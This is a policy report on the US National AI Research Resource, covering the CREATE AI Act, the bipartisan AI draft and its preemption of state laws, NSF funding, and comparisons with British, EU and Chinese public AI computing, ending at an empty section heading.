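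The draft would combine new rules for developers of the most advanced models with measures on jobs, cybersecurity and research. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and could owe up to $1 million a day for violations. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) adds that the leading companies would face outside audits twice a year.

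The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) covers NAIRR in section 423, starting on page 233. Its version is closer to the March 2025 bill than to the text the House committee adopted in June. It would require NSF to establish NAIRR within a year and would keep the steering subcommittee, the program office and the independent assessment. It would also make testing AI systems one of NAIRR's purposes. As written, the contested draft would give researchers a firmer commitment than the bill that passed committee 29–0.

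The company rules would hardly affect NAIRR's users. They apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or about 69 million GPU-hours at the H100 rate used earlier. The five university machines with H100-class chips would need almost six years to do that much work, even if they did nothing else.

### The fight over state laws

For three years, Section 121 of the draft would preempt state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people and companies use AI. According to a document from Trahan's office cited by Roll Call, the preempted laws would include a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The document describes the AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois as "federalized", with state attorneys general keeping the power to enforce the new national standards.

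The line between development and use would not always be clear. A state could still ban an AI toy that gives children dangerous advice, but could not tell the company how to train the model inside it. Lawyers could argue that a requirement to test the model before selling the toy regulates either development or use. Some opponents expect the preemption to reach further in practice than its wording suggests.

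The sponsors argue that one national standard would protect people without "smothering American innovation", as Trahan put it. The argument has some merit, since a company generally trains one model for the whole country and would struggle to follow conflicting state rules on training. The draft would also replace the state rules with federal ones, and the preemption would expire after three years.

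Carson, the ARI president who welcomed the CREATE AI Act, called the preemption of state laws a "generational mistake". He argued that states have acted on technology when Congress has not, and that the draft would turn minimum protections into a maximum. That argument is strongest for harms nobody has foreseen, because a state legislature could not respond to a new danger in how companies develop models until the three years ended. The Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but also opposed the preemption.

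The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the draft the best chance yet for significant federal action on AI, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labor groups. Tech Times reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours, though the party was not united, since three Democrats had released the draft.

### Whether NAIRR gains from joining the larger bill

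Combining NAIRR with a major AI law could help it pass, because leaders are more likely to make floor time for such a law than for a modest research program. NAIRR could also be one of the things that members who dislike preemption get in return for accepting it. Once the combined bill was on the floor, few members would fight over section 423.

However, NAIRR is probably too small to change many votes on preemption, while preemption could easily reduce support for NAIRR. The clearest example is ARI, which endorsed NAIRR as a separate bill and ran advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The sponsor lists are further evidence. Of the six House members who released the draft, only Obernolte and Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, also sponsor the CREATE AI Act. None of the act's 26 Democratic sponsors joined in releasing the draft.

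On balance, combining the CREATE AI Act with the larger bill would probably hurt NAIRR. The act's main problem is getting party leaders' attention, and the larger bill would add organized opposition and give more committees a say.

Obernolte seems to have kept both options open in June. At the committee meeting, several less controversial parts of the draft became their own bills, including NAIRR, the AI center at NIST and the templates for documenting models. In July he and Trahan also moved the rules for AI companies into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, describes it as a stand-alone bill drawn from the larger draft.

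The FRONTIER Act would set national standards for transparency, audits and incident reports, partly to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The lawmakers' summary, as Ripon Advance reports it, does not mention NAIRR. This keeps NAIRR out of the fight over preempting state laws for now, but a deal on the FRONTIER Act would not automatically include NAIRR.

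No such deal was close by late November. Trahan and Obernolte had released a revised outline of the FRONTIER Act, but committee disputes over who should lead were slowing AI legislation, according to *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026), a summary that draws on *New York Times* reporting. The CREATE AI Act has largely avoided that problem in the House, where only one committee has to approve it.

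### Starting again in 2027

If none of these routes works by January 3, supporters will have to introduce a third version. They would start with tested drafts and sponsors in both parties, but the earlier attempts were slow. The first House bill took almost 14 months to reach a committee vote after introduction, and the second took 15. At that pace, a bill introduced in January 2027 would get a committee vote in spring 2028. In the Senate, supporters took nearly 16 months to introduce S. 4441 after the first bill lapsed.

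Democratic control of both chambers could speed up the next attempt but would not guarantee passage, since the earlier Senate bill lapsed while Democrats controlled that chamber.

NAIRR could also become part of the preemption dispute again. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Smith, 2026) suggests that the election could lead to a federal AI standard, and the bill's writers may want to include popular programs such as NAIRR. NAIRR's sponsors would then have to decide whether to wait for the larger bill or press for a separate vote early in the year.

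With a new bill, the sponsors could at least revise the text by restoring the independent assessment and the priority for safety research, or by adding a funding target. Each change might lose some Republican votes, but a Democratic House could pass the bill without them. Passage would be harder in the Senate, where 56 Democrats would still need four Republicans to end debate if anyone objected.

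## The NSF operations center and the money available without the Act

NSF has already set up much of the organization that the CREATE AI Act describes. On September 1, 2026, while H.R. 2385 awaited a House vote, the agency announced a NAIRR Operations Center. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it, working with TACC, the Texas center with the Horizon machine. Bruch puts the award at $35 million over five years.

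The competition for the award took a year. NSF published its call for proposals in September 2025, a few months before the pilot's planned end, and proposals were due February 4, 2026. The award is a cooperative agreement, a type of grant in which the agency stays closely involved in the work.

### What the center will do

The center will coordinate the agencies, universities and companies that supply NAIRR's computing, data and models. It will also run the website, train users and help them when something goes wrong. Users will have a forum and elect its chair and board.

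The call for proposals, NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), sets the schedule. If the schedule started with the announcement, the center must give NSF a detailed plan in December 2026 and replace the pilot's website by September 2027. By then it must also propose how to handle applications and user support, which separately funded teams handle now. It has until September 2028 to finish taking over from the pilot, and NSF will review its performance then. Applicants will probably notice little change in the first year.

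NSF oversees the center through a NAIRR office in its Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure. The Senate text would create a program office there, so on this point the bill would mostly write the current arrangement into law.

The center also closely resembles the operating entity in the House substitute. If NSF gave it that role under the House text, its staff would probably have to be US citizens, nationals or permanent residents. NSF's call had no such rule, even for the center's director, so the center might have to reassign people it had already hired.

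The center's duties include measuring NAIRR's success. NSF suggests counting users, patents and startups, and tracking the share of papers at top AI conferences that acknowledge NAIRR. Most of these numbers would rise as the program grew, even if many users could have found computing elsewhere, so they would not fill the main gap in the evidence on the pilot. NSF says only that it "may" pay for a separate evaluator.

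### What the $35 million may not buy

Under the call for proposals, the center may not spend the award on research projects or on buying and running the computers that researchers use. It also may not hold competitions to choose and fund new suppliers of computing, but it may operate supporting equipment, such as the servers behind the website. NSF expects it to begin with existing data repositories instead of building its own.

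A researcher who needs 50,000 GPU-hours will therefore get none of them from the $35 million. The center can help that researcher find a suitable machine, apply for time and get the code running. This help is worth paying for, especially for newcomers, but it does not shorten the wait for a machine that is already full.

The NAIRR task force also kept operations separate from computing, but it set aside $375 million a year for computing. The new center has no comparable fund.

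The award averages $7 million a year. If each employee cost $200,000 a year, including benefits and overhead, the full amount would pay for 35 people. The task force wanted $60 million in a normal year for its operating entity, more than eight times as much. The gap is somewhat smaller than that because the teams that still handle the pilot's applications and user support are funded separately, but NSF doesn't appear to have published what they cost.

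Companies' main pledges with a dollar value at the pilot's launch add up to about $56 million, equal to eight years of the center's funding. But the companies valued their own services, and they made the pledges for the pilot, not as annual commitments. By January 2026 applicants could no longer request NVIDIA's cloud. The center will depend heavily on resources that their owners can withdraw, and it has no money to replace them.

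### What Congress has provided so far

Fiscal year 2026 ran from October 2025 through September 2026. Congress does not appear to have set a separate amount for NAIRR in fiscal year 2024 or 2025. The $30 million that Senator Heinrich included in a 2025 spending bill never took effect, because Congress passed a full-year stopgap law instead of the regular bills. The stopgap law kept NSF's funding at the 2024 level, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*.

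The final fiscal year 2026 package, in January 2026, provided $30 million specifically for NAIRR, according to an overview by the University of Colorado. The House Appropriations Committee had proposed $25 million for the pilot (Council of Graduate Schools, *House Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary*, 2025), and the Senate committee had proposed $30 million (Council of Graduate Schools, *Senate Appropriations CJS FY 2026 Bill Summary*, 2025).

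NSF as a whole received $8.75 billion that year, so NAIRR's share was about a third of 1%. NSF did not identify in its announcement which part of its budget pays for the center. If the center's $7 million came out of NAIRR's $30 million, the remaining $23 million would buy 11.5 million GPU-hours at the illustrative price of $2 per hour. The task force wanted at least 192 million GPU-hours at the opening.

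Pilot projects also get time on supercomputers that NSF funds through other programs, so the $30 million is only part of the federal contribution. For example, the agency requested $81 million for 2027 to continue building the national computing facility that TACC leads, which NAIRR users are likely to rely on.

Congress usually sets amounts for individual NSF programs in an explanatory statement that accompanies the spending law, not in the law's text. The 2026 law gives its statement the same effect on the allocation of funds as a conference committee's report, according to the Congressional Record (2026). Agencies normally follow such statements because the committees that write them also write the agencies' next budget. But a statement is generally weaker than an amount set in the law itself, so an administration would have more room to argue that it could move the money.

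NSF has also been slow to spend money that Congress provided. At a House Science Committee hearing in July 2026, lawmakers asked the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, about nearly $1 billion in held-up NSF grants. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that Kratsios was not aware of the details. NSF does not appear to have published how much of NAIRR's $30 million it has spent.

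### The budget for 2027

NSF's plans for NAIRR have become more ambitious while its requested budget has stayed very low. In its request for 2026, NSF described the pilot as a "proof of concept" for a possible full program. A year later, in its *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), NSF promised to support moving NAIRR "beyond the pilot stage", but the chapter on AI gives no separate amount for NAIRR.

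The 2027 request would cut NSF's budget to $3.96 billion, 56% less than in 2025, excluding money for a new Antarctic ship. AI would do better than most fields, but its funding would still fall 32% over the same period, to $655 million. NSF would probably protect NAIRR from the deepest cuts, but it would have much less money to reallocate.

Congress has not accepted cuts on that scale. The House Appropriations Committee voted 32–28 on May 13 to approve $7 billion for NSF, according to O'Toole's *House Appropriations Committee Advances FY27 Spending Bill With NSF Cut*. The Senate committee released its draft in November after a long delay, according to McKenzie's *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (2026). The draft would give NSF about $8.83 billion, according to *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an analysis by Stand Up for Science Foundation, an advocacy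 group that opposes the cuts.

The last column below shows what NAIRR would get if its share of NSF's budget stayed at its 2026 level. These amounts are illustrative, and no one has proposed them.

| Proposal for 2027 | NSF total | Change from 2026 | NAIRR at its 2026 share |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's request | $3.96 billion | −55% | $13.6 million |
| House committee | $7 billion | −20% | $24 million |
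| Senate committee draft | $8.83 billion | +1% | $30.3 million |

The Senate figure is probably the best guide to the outcome, because the House also started at about $7 billion in 2026 and the final law was $1.8 billion higher, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. Still, under the highest of the three projections, NAIRR would only stay at its current level. The Senate Appropriations Committee's summary of its draft, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, mentions AI among the fields NSF should lead in but gives no amount for NAIRR.

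A stopgap law funds the government until December 11. If Congress extends it into January, the new Democratic majorities will write the final bill. If Congress extends it for the whole year, as it did in 2025, NSF will have more freedom to decide how much NAIRR gets.

### Other federal programs for AI research

NAIRR is one of several federal programs that offer scientists AI resources, and some of the others are much larger. The closest in purpose is NSF's State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs program. NSF announced it in August 2026 with $100 million, more than three times NAIRR's 2026 appropriation. In each hub, state and local governments, universities, companies and philanthropies would jointly give researchers, students and educators more computing.

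The hubs could relieve some of NAIRR's shortage, and NSF says the operations center will coordinate with them. A hub adds to the national supply if it gives time to researchers across the country through the NAIRR website, but if it serves mainly its own region, a professor in a state without a hub gains little. States and universities with money to contribute may also find it easier to win a hub, which would do little for the under-resourced institutions that the pilot has struggled to reach.

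NSF's data programs overlap with NAIRR less and should mostly help it. Integrated Data Systems and Services supports national data infrastructure. Another program, which NSF announced in July 2026, will help research communities improve existing datasets that AI systems can't readily use. For example, if scientists had spent twenty years recording river levels in incompatible formats, a grant could pay to standardize and document the records, which the operations center has no budget of its own to do. The center could then connect the records to NAIRR.

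NSF also contributed $75 million, and NVIDIA $77 million, to an Allen Institute for AI project to develop "fully open" models for science, according to an NSF bulletin. NSF's share is two and a half times NAIRR's 2026 appropriation. If the institute releases the training data and code as well as the weights, researchers will be able to trace a model's behavior back to its training, which they can't do with the leading companies' models. They would still need GPUs to do this, so the project could increase demand for NAIRR.

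The largest sums are for using AI to speed up science. In July 2026 Kratsios told the House Science Committee that the government would spend $5 billion on this, including research awards, datasets and facilities. Kovac reports that the money will come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and Kratsios expected total federal research funding to fall in 2027. So at least part of the $5 billion will probably be taken from other research. NAIRR could receive some of it as shared infrastructure, or lose money to new programs that the White House prefers.

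Kovac links the pledge to the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to use AI for scientific discovery. The Energy Department has a central role because its national laboratories run some of the country's largest computers. *President Releases FY 27 Budget Request*, a Duke University newsletter, reports that the president's 2027 request includes $1.2 billion for seven AI supercomputers at two of these laboratories, Argonne and Oak Ridge. That is 40 times NAIRR's 2026 appropriation, although the newsletter rightly calls the whole request "mostly a wish list".

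These machines could help NAIRR's users more than any likely increase in NAIRR's own budget. The department has previously shared its Summit supercomputer with the pilot. If it set aside 5% of seven new supercomputers for NAIRR, that share would be worth about $60 million at the requested price. The department is not obliged to do this, and laboratory scientists working on the Genesis Mission will want the same computing time.

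Ashley Atkins, the operations center's deputy director, told Bruch that the center is "specifically aligned" with the Genesis Mission. That is sensible, since the money is going to Genesis and the center depends on the administration's support, but it could affect which projects get attention. Genesis mainly uses AI in fields such as physics and biology, while NAIRR's four goals also include making AI systems easier to interpret, more secure and more trustworthy. A team studying how models deceive their users fits NAIRR's goals much better than it fits the Genesis Mission.

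### What a law would add

NSF can currently end NAIRR without asking Congress. Under the call for proposals, the center's funding depends on its performance, the money available and "NAIRR priorities", and NSF would have a large say in all three. The five-year award runs until about September 2031. The president who takes office in January 2029 will still be serving when NSF decides whether to renew it, and could let the center close.

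The CREATE AI Act would make ending the program harder by giving NSF a legal duty, though under the House text that duty would apply only once the director found the pilot successful. An administration that wanted to end the program would then have to get the law changed or openly disregard it.

Recent events at NSF suggest that some administrations would disregard it. The National Science Board, which helps set NSF's policies, has existed in law since 1950. According to the Stand Up for Science Foundation, Senate appropriators express alarm at the dismissal of the entire board in the material accompanying their 2027 draft. They also object that the administration did not comply with Congress's 2026 package, which barred cuts of more than 5% to any of NSF's directorates, the divisions that fund each field.

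The pilot outlasted its executive order because two administrations in a row wanted it, which also suggests that political support has mattered more to NAIRR than legal status. A law would be most useful against neglect, for instance if a future NSF director had no objection to NAIRR but wanted to save money. Congress could invoke the law if that director tried to close NAIRR, but it would have weaker grounds to object if NSF kept NAIRR open and made it very small.

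The authority to charge fees would help less, because the charges would have to reflect costs. If a startup bought $100,000 worth of computing, its fee would cover what it used and leave little or nothing to support a professor who couldn't pay. Fees could therefore expand NAIRR without expanding free access.

The House text expressly allows other agencies to fund NAIRR. This might matter more, because the Energy Department plans to spend far more on AI computing than NSF has available for NAIRR, but the department's leaders would still have to be willing to contribute.

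### Why the money is a separate problem

Congress gave NAIRR $30 million in 2026 without the CREATE AI Act, and it could provide $300 million in 2027 the same way. If the act passed but the appropriation stayed at $30 million, researchers would get about as many GPU-hours as before.

The Act might help supporters win larger appropriations later, since a program established in law is easier to defend than a pilot, but that effect can be weak. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized $17.8 billion for NSF in fiscal year 2026, according to a table in NSF's 2027 budget request. Congress appropriated $8.75 billion, less than half. Unlike that law, the CREATE AI Act doesn't set a funding target.

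The spending bill therefore matters more than the CREATE AI Act to a researcher who wants GPU-hours in 2027, but the act matters more to someone deciding whether to build a five-year research program or a new course around NAIRR.

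## Public AI computing in Britain, the European Union and China

Other governments have promised far more money for public AI computing than Congress has given NAIRR. In their *Fortune* op-ed, *One rare bipartisan AI bill is moving through Congress*, Björkman and Brewer (2026) present Britain's AI Research Resource, the European Union's InvestAI initiative and China's National Integrated Computing Network as competition for the United States. Only the British program closely resembles NAIRR. InvestAI is mostly a plan to attract private investment, and the Chinese network appears to be a way of pooling data centers for general use.

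### Britain's machines

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) gives British researchers, small companies and public bodies free time on supercomputers. *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament by the minister Narayan (2026), describes these machines as "publicly owned". AIRR opened in July 2025 with two of them. According to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol has 5,448 NVIDIA GH200 chips, and Dawn at the University of Cambridge had 1,024 Intel chips.

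Narayan told Parliament that neither number had changed by April 2026. As other countries kept building, Isambard-AI fell from 11th to 15th in a ranking of the world's most powerful supercomputers in the year to November 2026, and Dawn fell from 92nd to 117th (Salmon, 2026, *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*).

A new machine called Zenith has since replaced Dawn, according to Cambridge University Hospitals, so the 2025 counts no longer describe AIRR as a whole. Zenith entered early service in August 2026. The University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide* lists eight AMD chips per server but not the number of servers.

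Isambard-AI has four times as many GPUs as the NAIRR pilot's five university machines with H100-class chips had in total in January 2026, although Britain has about a fifth of the US population. Its GPUs are of the same generation as the H100 and, running around the clock, would supply about 48 million GPU-hours a year. But NAIRR also offers older machines and company clouds, and the Horizon system in Texas should narrow the gap.

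### How Britain allocates the time

AIRR had three main access routes in 2026, which Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* compares. UKRI (UK Research and Innovation) is Britain's main public research funder.

| Route | Who it is for | GPU-hours per project | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers from universities, industry and other organizations | Up to 10,000 | Up to 3 months |
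| Rapid Access | Small and medium-sized companies | Up to 20,000 | Up to 3 months |
| AI Open Access | Any UK-based team working in a priority area | 50,000 to 1.4 million | 6 or 12 months |

The largest route had a budget of up to 8 million GPU-hours, according to the UK government's *AI open access call* (2026). That is about a sixth of what Isambard-AI could supply in a year, and enough for 160 projects of the smallest size or five of the largest.

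Each applicant to that route reviews up to five other applicants' proposals, drawn from a separate pool so that the scores can't affect the reviewer's own ranking. Anyone who misses the review deadline is rejected. Officials then sort the proposals into three tiers. The top tier gets computing time first, and if there isn't enough for everyone in a tier, a partly random draw helps decide who receives it. In the NAIRR pilot, by contrast, the companies and computing centers that supply the resources sit on the committee that matches projects to machines.

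AIRR provides no cash, so British academics have the same problem as NAIRR users who cannot pay a student to do the work. Companies on the Open Access route must cover part of their project's cost. The donated computing can make up at most 70% of eligible costs for a small company's feasibility study, and at most 35% for a medium-sized company developing a product.

Britain is more willing than the United States to concentrate its computing. The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), includes the principle "Inclusivity, but not equality". Anyone may apply, but the government doesn't want to spread capacity thinly. It can also pause existing projects when an urgent national need arises.

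The Open Access priorities are materials science, fusion, medicine, engineering biology, quantum technology and AI for scientific discovery. They do not include AI safety. The government reserves time for its AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models and decides how to use its share. A university team studying how models deceive their users has no reserved time, so it would have to present its work as AI for scientific discovery or use the smaller Gateway allowance.

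### How much of the £2 billion is real

The British government's "up to £2 billion" by 2030 is for several kinds of public computing. Just over £1 billion is for expanding AIRR, though the op-ed describes the whole sum as AIRR funding. Up to £750 million is for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh, which will run conventional scientific simulations as well as AI. Salmon notes a long dispute between the Labour government and its predecessor over whether anyone had allocated money for the Edinburgh machine.

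AIRR's first stage cost far less. Salmon puts the investment at £250 million, and the UK government expects to have spent more than £350 million on Isambard-AI and Dawn by 2030.

Most of the expansion is still a plan. In July 2026 the department began looking for a site for a new AIRR machine with a budget of £750 million, the same figure as for Edinburgh but a separate project. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026) divides the budget three ways:

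- £150 million for novel chips designed to run finished models
- £250 million for more specialized hardware
- £350 million for established hardware, the data center and related infrastructure

The first part should open in early 2028 and the rest in the financial year 2029–30. The department had not chosen a host and said it was not obliged to award any money. Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, also lists a planned £250 million contract, expected to run from May 2026 to March 2030. The two projects together total £1 billion.

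The government wants AIRR's capacity to grow from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS by 2030. An exaFLOPS is a quintillion calculations per second. The main new machine is due to arrive in stages from 2028, so most of that twentyfold increase would have to come in the last two or three years, and any delay would push it past the deadline.

### What AIRR has achieved

Britain has published an evaluation of AIRR that the consultancy London Economics carried out for the government. NSF does not appear to have published one for the NAIRR pilot. Salmon reports that 43 universities ran 414 projects and that about two-fifths of all users credited AIRR with new innovations, products or services. Supply met demand in the period studied, but the consultants already saw signs that limited capacity was holding demand back as more companies gained access.

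Like the testimonials for NAIRR, the survey can't show what users would have done without the free computing. A companion report's central estimate is that Britain's public spending on AI computing as a whole returns £6 for every £1. This is weak evidence about what AIRR's academic users have produced so far.

A smaller British experiment could produce better evidence. In July 2026 the government offered about 20 small and medium-sized companies up to £400,000 each in commercial cloud computing. If too many applied, it would screen them and then hold a ballot, according to the UK government's *Cloud access call* (2026). It also expects unsuccessful applicants to take part in surveys and interviews. If the ballot went ahead, researchers could compare the winners with companies that lost only by chance. With about 20 winners, they could detect only a large effect, but NSF could use the same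 method on a larger scale when equally good proposals compete for the same GPU-hours.

### Europe's €200 billion

European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced InvestAI in February 2025 as a plan to "mobilize" €200 billion. In EU announcements, "mobilize" includes money the Commission hopes others will invest, as well as its own. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of the total, and InvestAI would add €50 billion, according to Dataconomy's *EU launches 200 billion AI investment plan to build AI gigafactories* (2025). At least three-quarters of the total is therefore private money.

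Some of the other €50 billion is also private. It includes €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large AI computing centers, and Euronews (2025) reported that private investors would provide about 70% of that. By July 2026 the plan had grown, and the EU invited bids for gigafactories with up to €10 billion in EU and national funding and a projected €20 billion from private investors, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026).

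That €10 billion is 5% of the €200 billion. It is unclear how the remaining €30 billion of the Commission's share divides between public and private money. According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, the EU's first contributions were to come from existing programs, including its main research fund, Horizon Europe. Some of the public money may therefore be diverted from other research.

Each gigafactory would have around 100,000 AI chips, about 18 times as many as Isambard-AI. The number of sites is uncertain. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform gives "at least 7", while ERA Portal Austria's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity* (2026) gives "up to seven". Bidding closed on November 12, so these centers cannot have produced any research yet.

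Companies will lead the gigafactories. The intended users include academics, start-ups, larger companies and public authorities. It is unclear how the operators will divide computing time among them or what academics will pay. Dataconomy reports that von der Leyen wanted InvestAI to focus on industrial and "mission-critical" applications, which suggests that university research is not the main purpose.

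The EU's existing "AI factories" are a closer precedent for NAIRR than the €200 billion initiative. These smaller centers are built around public supercomputers and have €10 billion in support from the EU and its member states. Researchers and businesses both use them, including some from Britain, which belongs to the EU's supercomputing partnership.

### China's two networks

China's national integrated computing network is an effort to make data centers in different regions work as one system. *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network* (Wang and Wu, 2026), an article from the state newspaper *People's Daily*, describes the network as part of the country's 2026–2030 Five-Year Plan. The article also connects it with "East Data, West Computing", a policy of sending computing work from the crowded east to data centers in the west.

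One part of the network is in Hubei province, where the local branch of China Mobile, a state-owned telecommunications company, has 27 city-level data centers and 42 smaller computing sites running or under construction. The branch adds other owners' idle capacity, and software sends each job to a suitable site. A manager at the company, quoted by the Digital China Summit (2026), says AI start-ups benefit because they can avoid large upfront costs.

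China's integrated network resembles a national cloud service more than a research program. NAIRR also borrows capacity from many owners, but it selects research projects and gives them free computing time. Chinese researchers may well use the network, but it is unclear how they get access, what they pay and whether they have any priority over companies.

China's national supercomputing network, built under the guidance of the science ministry, is the better counterpart to NAIRR. According to the Henan Provincial Government's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026), the network has more than 200,000 GPUs and is open to university researchers, institutes and small companies. The World Internet Conference (2026) reported that the number of Chinese-made AI chips at the network's main site, in Zhengzhou, rose from over 30,000 in February 2026 to 60,000 in April.

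These numbers come from Chinese government bodies and state media. *China doubles 'AI for science' computing scale in two months* (2026), in the Malaysian newspaper The Star, also relies on the official *Beijing Daily* for the claim that researchers can run their most critical work there free of "external control". China is clearly building at a large scale, but a chip count doesn't show how fast the chips are, how many hours go to academics or what those academics have discovered. It is also unclear how far the two networks overlap, so adding their capacities could count some data centers twice.

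### Which figures can be compared

| Program | Machines | Public money | Users | Results so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | Borrowed from NSF-funded centers, other agencies and companies | $30 million in fiscal 2026, plus machines funded separately | US-based researchers, teachers and students; some small companies | Over 800 research projects; no public evaluation |
| Britain's AIRR | Publicly owned, with some rented cloud | £250 million for the first stage; over £1 billion promised by 2030 | UK researchers, small companies and public bodies | 414 university projects; published evaluation |
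| EU AI factories | Public supercomputers | €10 billion in support | Researchers and businesses | No clear basis for comparison |
| EU gigafactories | Company-led, not yet built | Up to €10 billion | Companies, academics and public authorities | None yet |
| China's integrated network | Pooled from many owners | Unclear | Start-ups; researchers' access unclear | Growth in capacity |
| China's supercomputing network | Linked supercomputers | Unclear | Researchers, institutes and small companies | Growth in capacity; research results unclear |

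GPU-hours on similar chips are the fairest measure, and by that measure Britain compares well with the United States. Its Open Access route starts at 50,000 GPU-hours, the same amount the NYU team received in the NAIRR pilot's first round, and the British chips are faster. However, NAIRR sets no upper limit on requests, so the largest American awards could match or exceed the British ones. Comparing China's GPU total in this way would require knowing which chips it includes.

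Project counts are less useful. Britain's 414 covers only university projects during the evaluation period, while NAIRR's 800 runs to September 2026.

AIRR's promised £1 billion averages roughly £200 million a year to 2030, several times NAIRR's $30 million. But the British figure includes buying supercomputers, which NSF pays for mostly outside NAIRR's budget. Adding the $81 million NSF requested for the Texas computing facility in 2027 would bring the American figure to $111 million, although NAIRR users will get only part of that facility's time. Britain, a much smaller country, still appears to be planning to spend more.

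The €200 billion is not comparable to NAIRR's budget, because a matching American figure would have to include private spending on data centers. DSIT put the commitments of the largest cloud companies, most of them American, at over $300 billion in 2025 alone.

Who owns the machines may matter more to researchers than any of these totals. Companies can withdraw the resources they lend to NAIRR, whereas the British government sets the access rules for AIRR's machines and will do the same for the new one. Neither version of the CREATE AI Act would require NSF to buy machines, so neither would guarantee it the same control over access.

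## The Fortune op-ed and the objections to its argument

On July 1, 2026, six days after the House committee vote, *Fortune* published an op-ed by Neil Björkman and Betsy Brewer urging Congress to pass the CREATE AI Act. Björkman heads US government affairs at Cognizant, a large technology company that builds and runs software for other businesses, and Brewer is a senior manager of government affairs there. They wrote that members had introduced more than 300 AI bills in this Congress and that the CREATE AI Act "should jump the line".

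Their argument has five main premises:

1. A handful of companies hold the tools of advanced AI research.
2. The pilot removed the cost barrier for other researchers, and a permanent program would keep it removed.
3. Other countries are investing in public AI computing, so the United States should too.
4. Researchers with public resources could test private AI models without a profit motive.
5. The bill puts no burden on companies and avoids the contested questions of AI policy.

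Nobody appears to have published an argument against the 2026 House or Senate text. The objections come mostly from critics of earlier versions, opponents of government AI programs in general, and supporters of NAIRR who doubt parts of the plan.

### What Cognizant stands to gain

Björkman and Brewer disclose that they work for Cognizant. They also write that public research could support the company's AI products by building the trust customers need before they use AI in clinics, fraud detection or old government computer systems. They don't mention that Cognizant had formally endorsed the bill. Sen. Todd Young's April announcement lists the company among seven supporters and quotes its chief executive, Ravi Kumar S, praising the bill.

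Cognizant's direct stake looks small. It is too large to count as a small business, so its engineers would normally be ineligible to use NAIRR under either text. The company would benefit from published research and from graduates with AI experience, but so would its competitors. It therefore has less to gain than a company that sells cloud computing. Still, people whose job is to influence Congress have little reason to dwell on the weaknesses of a bill their employer supports.

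### Who holds the tools of AI research

Björkman and Brewer write that the computing, curated data and evaluation tools behind advanced AI "sit almost exclusively inside a handful of private companies". MacKenzie made nearly the same point when he endorsed the bill on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation. Industry accounts for over 90% of notable models, which supports the claim.

The claim is strongest for computing, though anyone with enough money can rent GPUs by the hour, and universities mainly lack the budget. It is weakest for evaluation tools, because academics wrote many of the standard tests. For example, a team led by a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, created MMLU, which was for years a common measure of a model's general knowledge.

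Companies hold huge private datasets, but the act would not open them. NAIRR's data would come from government agencies and from other organizations that volunteered it. This data might be more useful to a scientist studying rivers or cancer than anything a chatbot company owns, but it would not help researchers find out what a chatbot learned from its training data.

The op-ed also says that the most important advances come from the overlap of universities, government and industry, but gives no example. ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, would have been a good one. Fei-Fei Li, who later proposed the national research cloud, led the academic team that built it. In 2012 a University of Toronto team used it to train an image-recognition model on two NVIDIA chips made for video games, and the result helped start the current AI boom. Training took about six days, or under 300 GPU-hours.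 A NAIRR user could easily run an experiment of that size today.

### Whether the pilot removed the barrier

Björkman and Brewer write that the pilot "removed cost barriers" and call the bill "proven in pilot form". More accurately, the pilot lowered the barriers for the projects it accepted. It turned other applicants away, and NSF has not published an evaluation showing how many of the accepted projects depended on it.

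Klosowski, who supports shared computing, wants better evidence before the program expands. In November 2026 he proposed that NSF's new operations center run a small round of projects in which institutions pool computing and data. NSF would then publish what the projects cost, which ones got access to resources they needed, and how well the safeguards worked.

That is good advice for a large expansion, but neither text of the CREATE AI Act mandates one. Continuing a $30-million-a-year program requires much less proof than building the $2.6 billion version. The bill's main weakness is that the House committee removed the independent assessment, so if Congress considers a larger NAIRR in a few years, it may have no better evidence than it has now.

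The op-ed also overstates what the act would do for startups. It says the thousands of AI companies between the giants and "the next great startup" would gain the most. Under both texts, a startup with only private investors would normally need special approval to use NAIRR. Most AI companies would therefore benefit indirectly, by reading the research or hiring the people who did it. The op-ed also predicts "substantial job creation" but gives no estimate.

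### A permanent program with no guaranteed money

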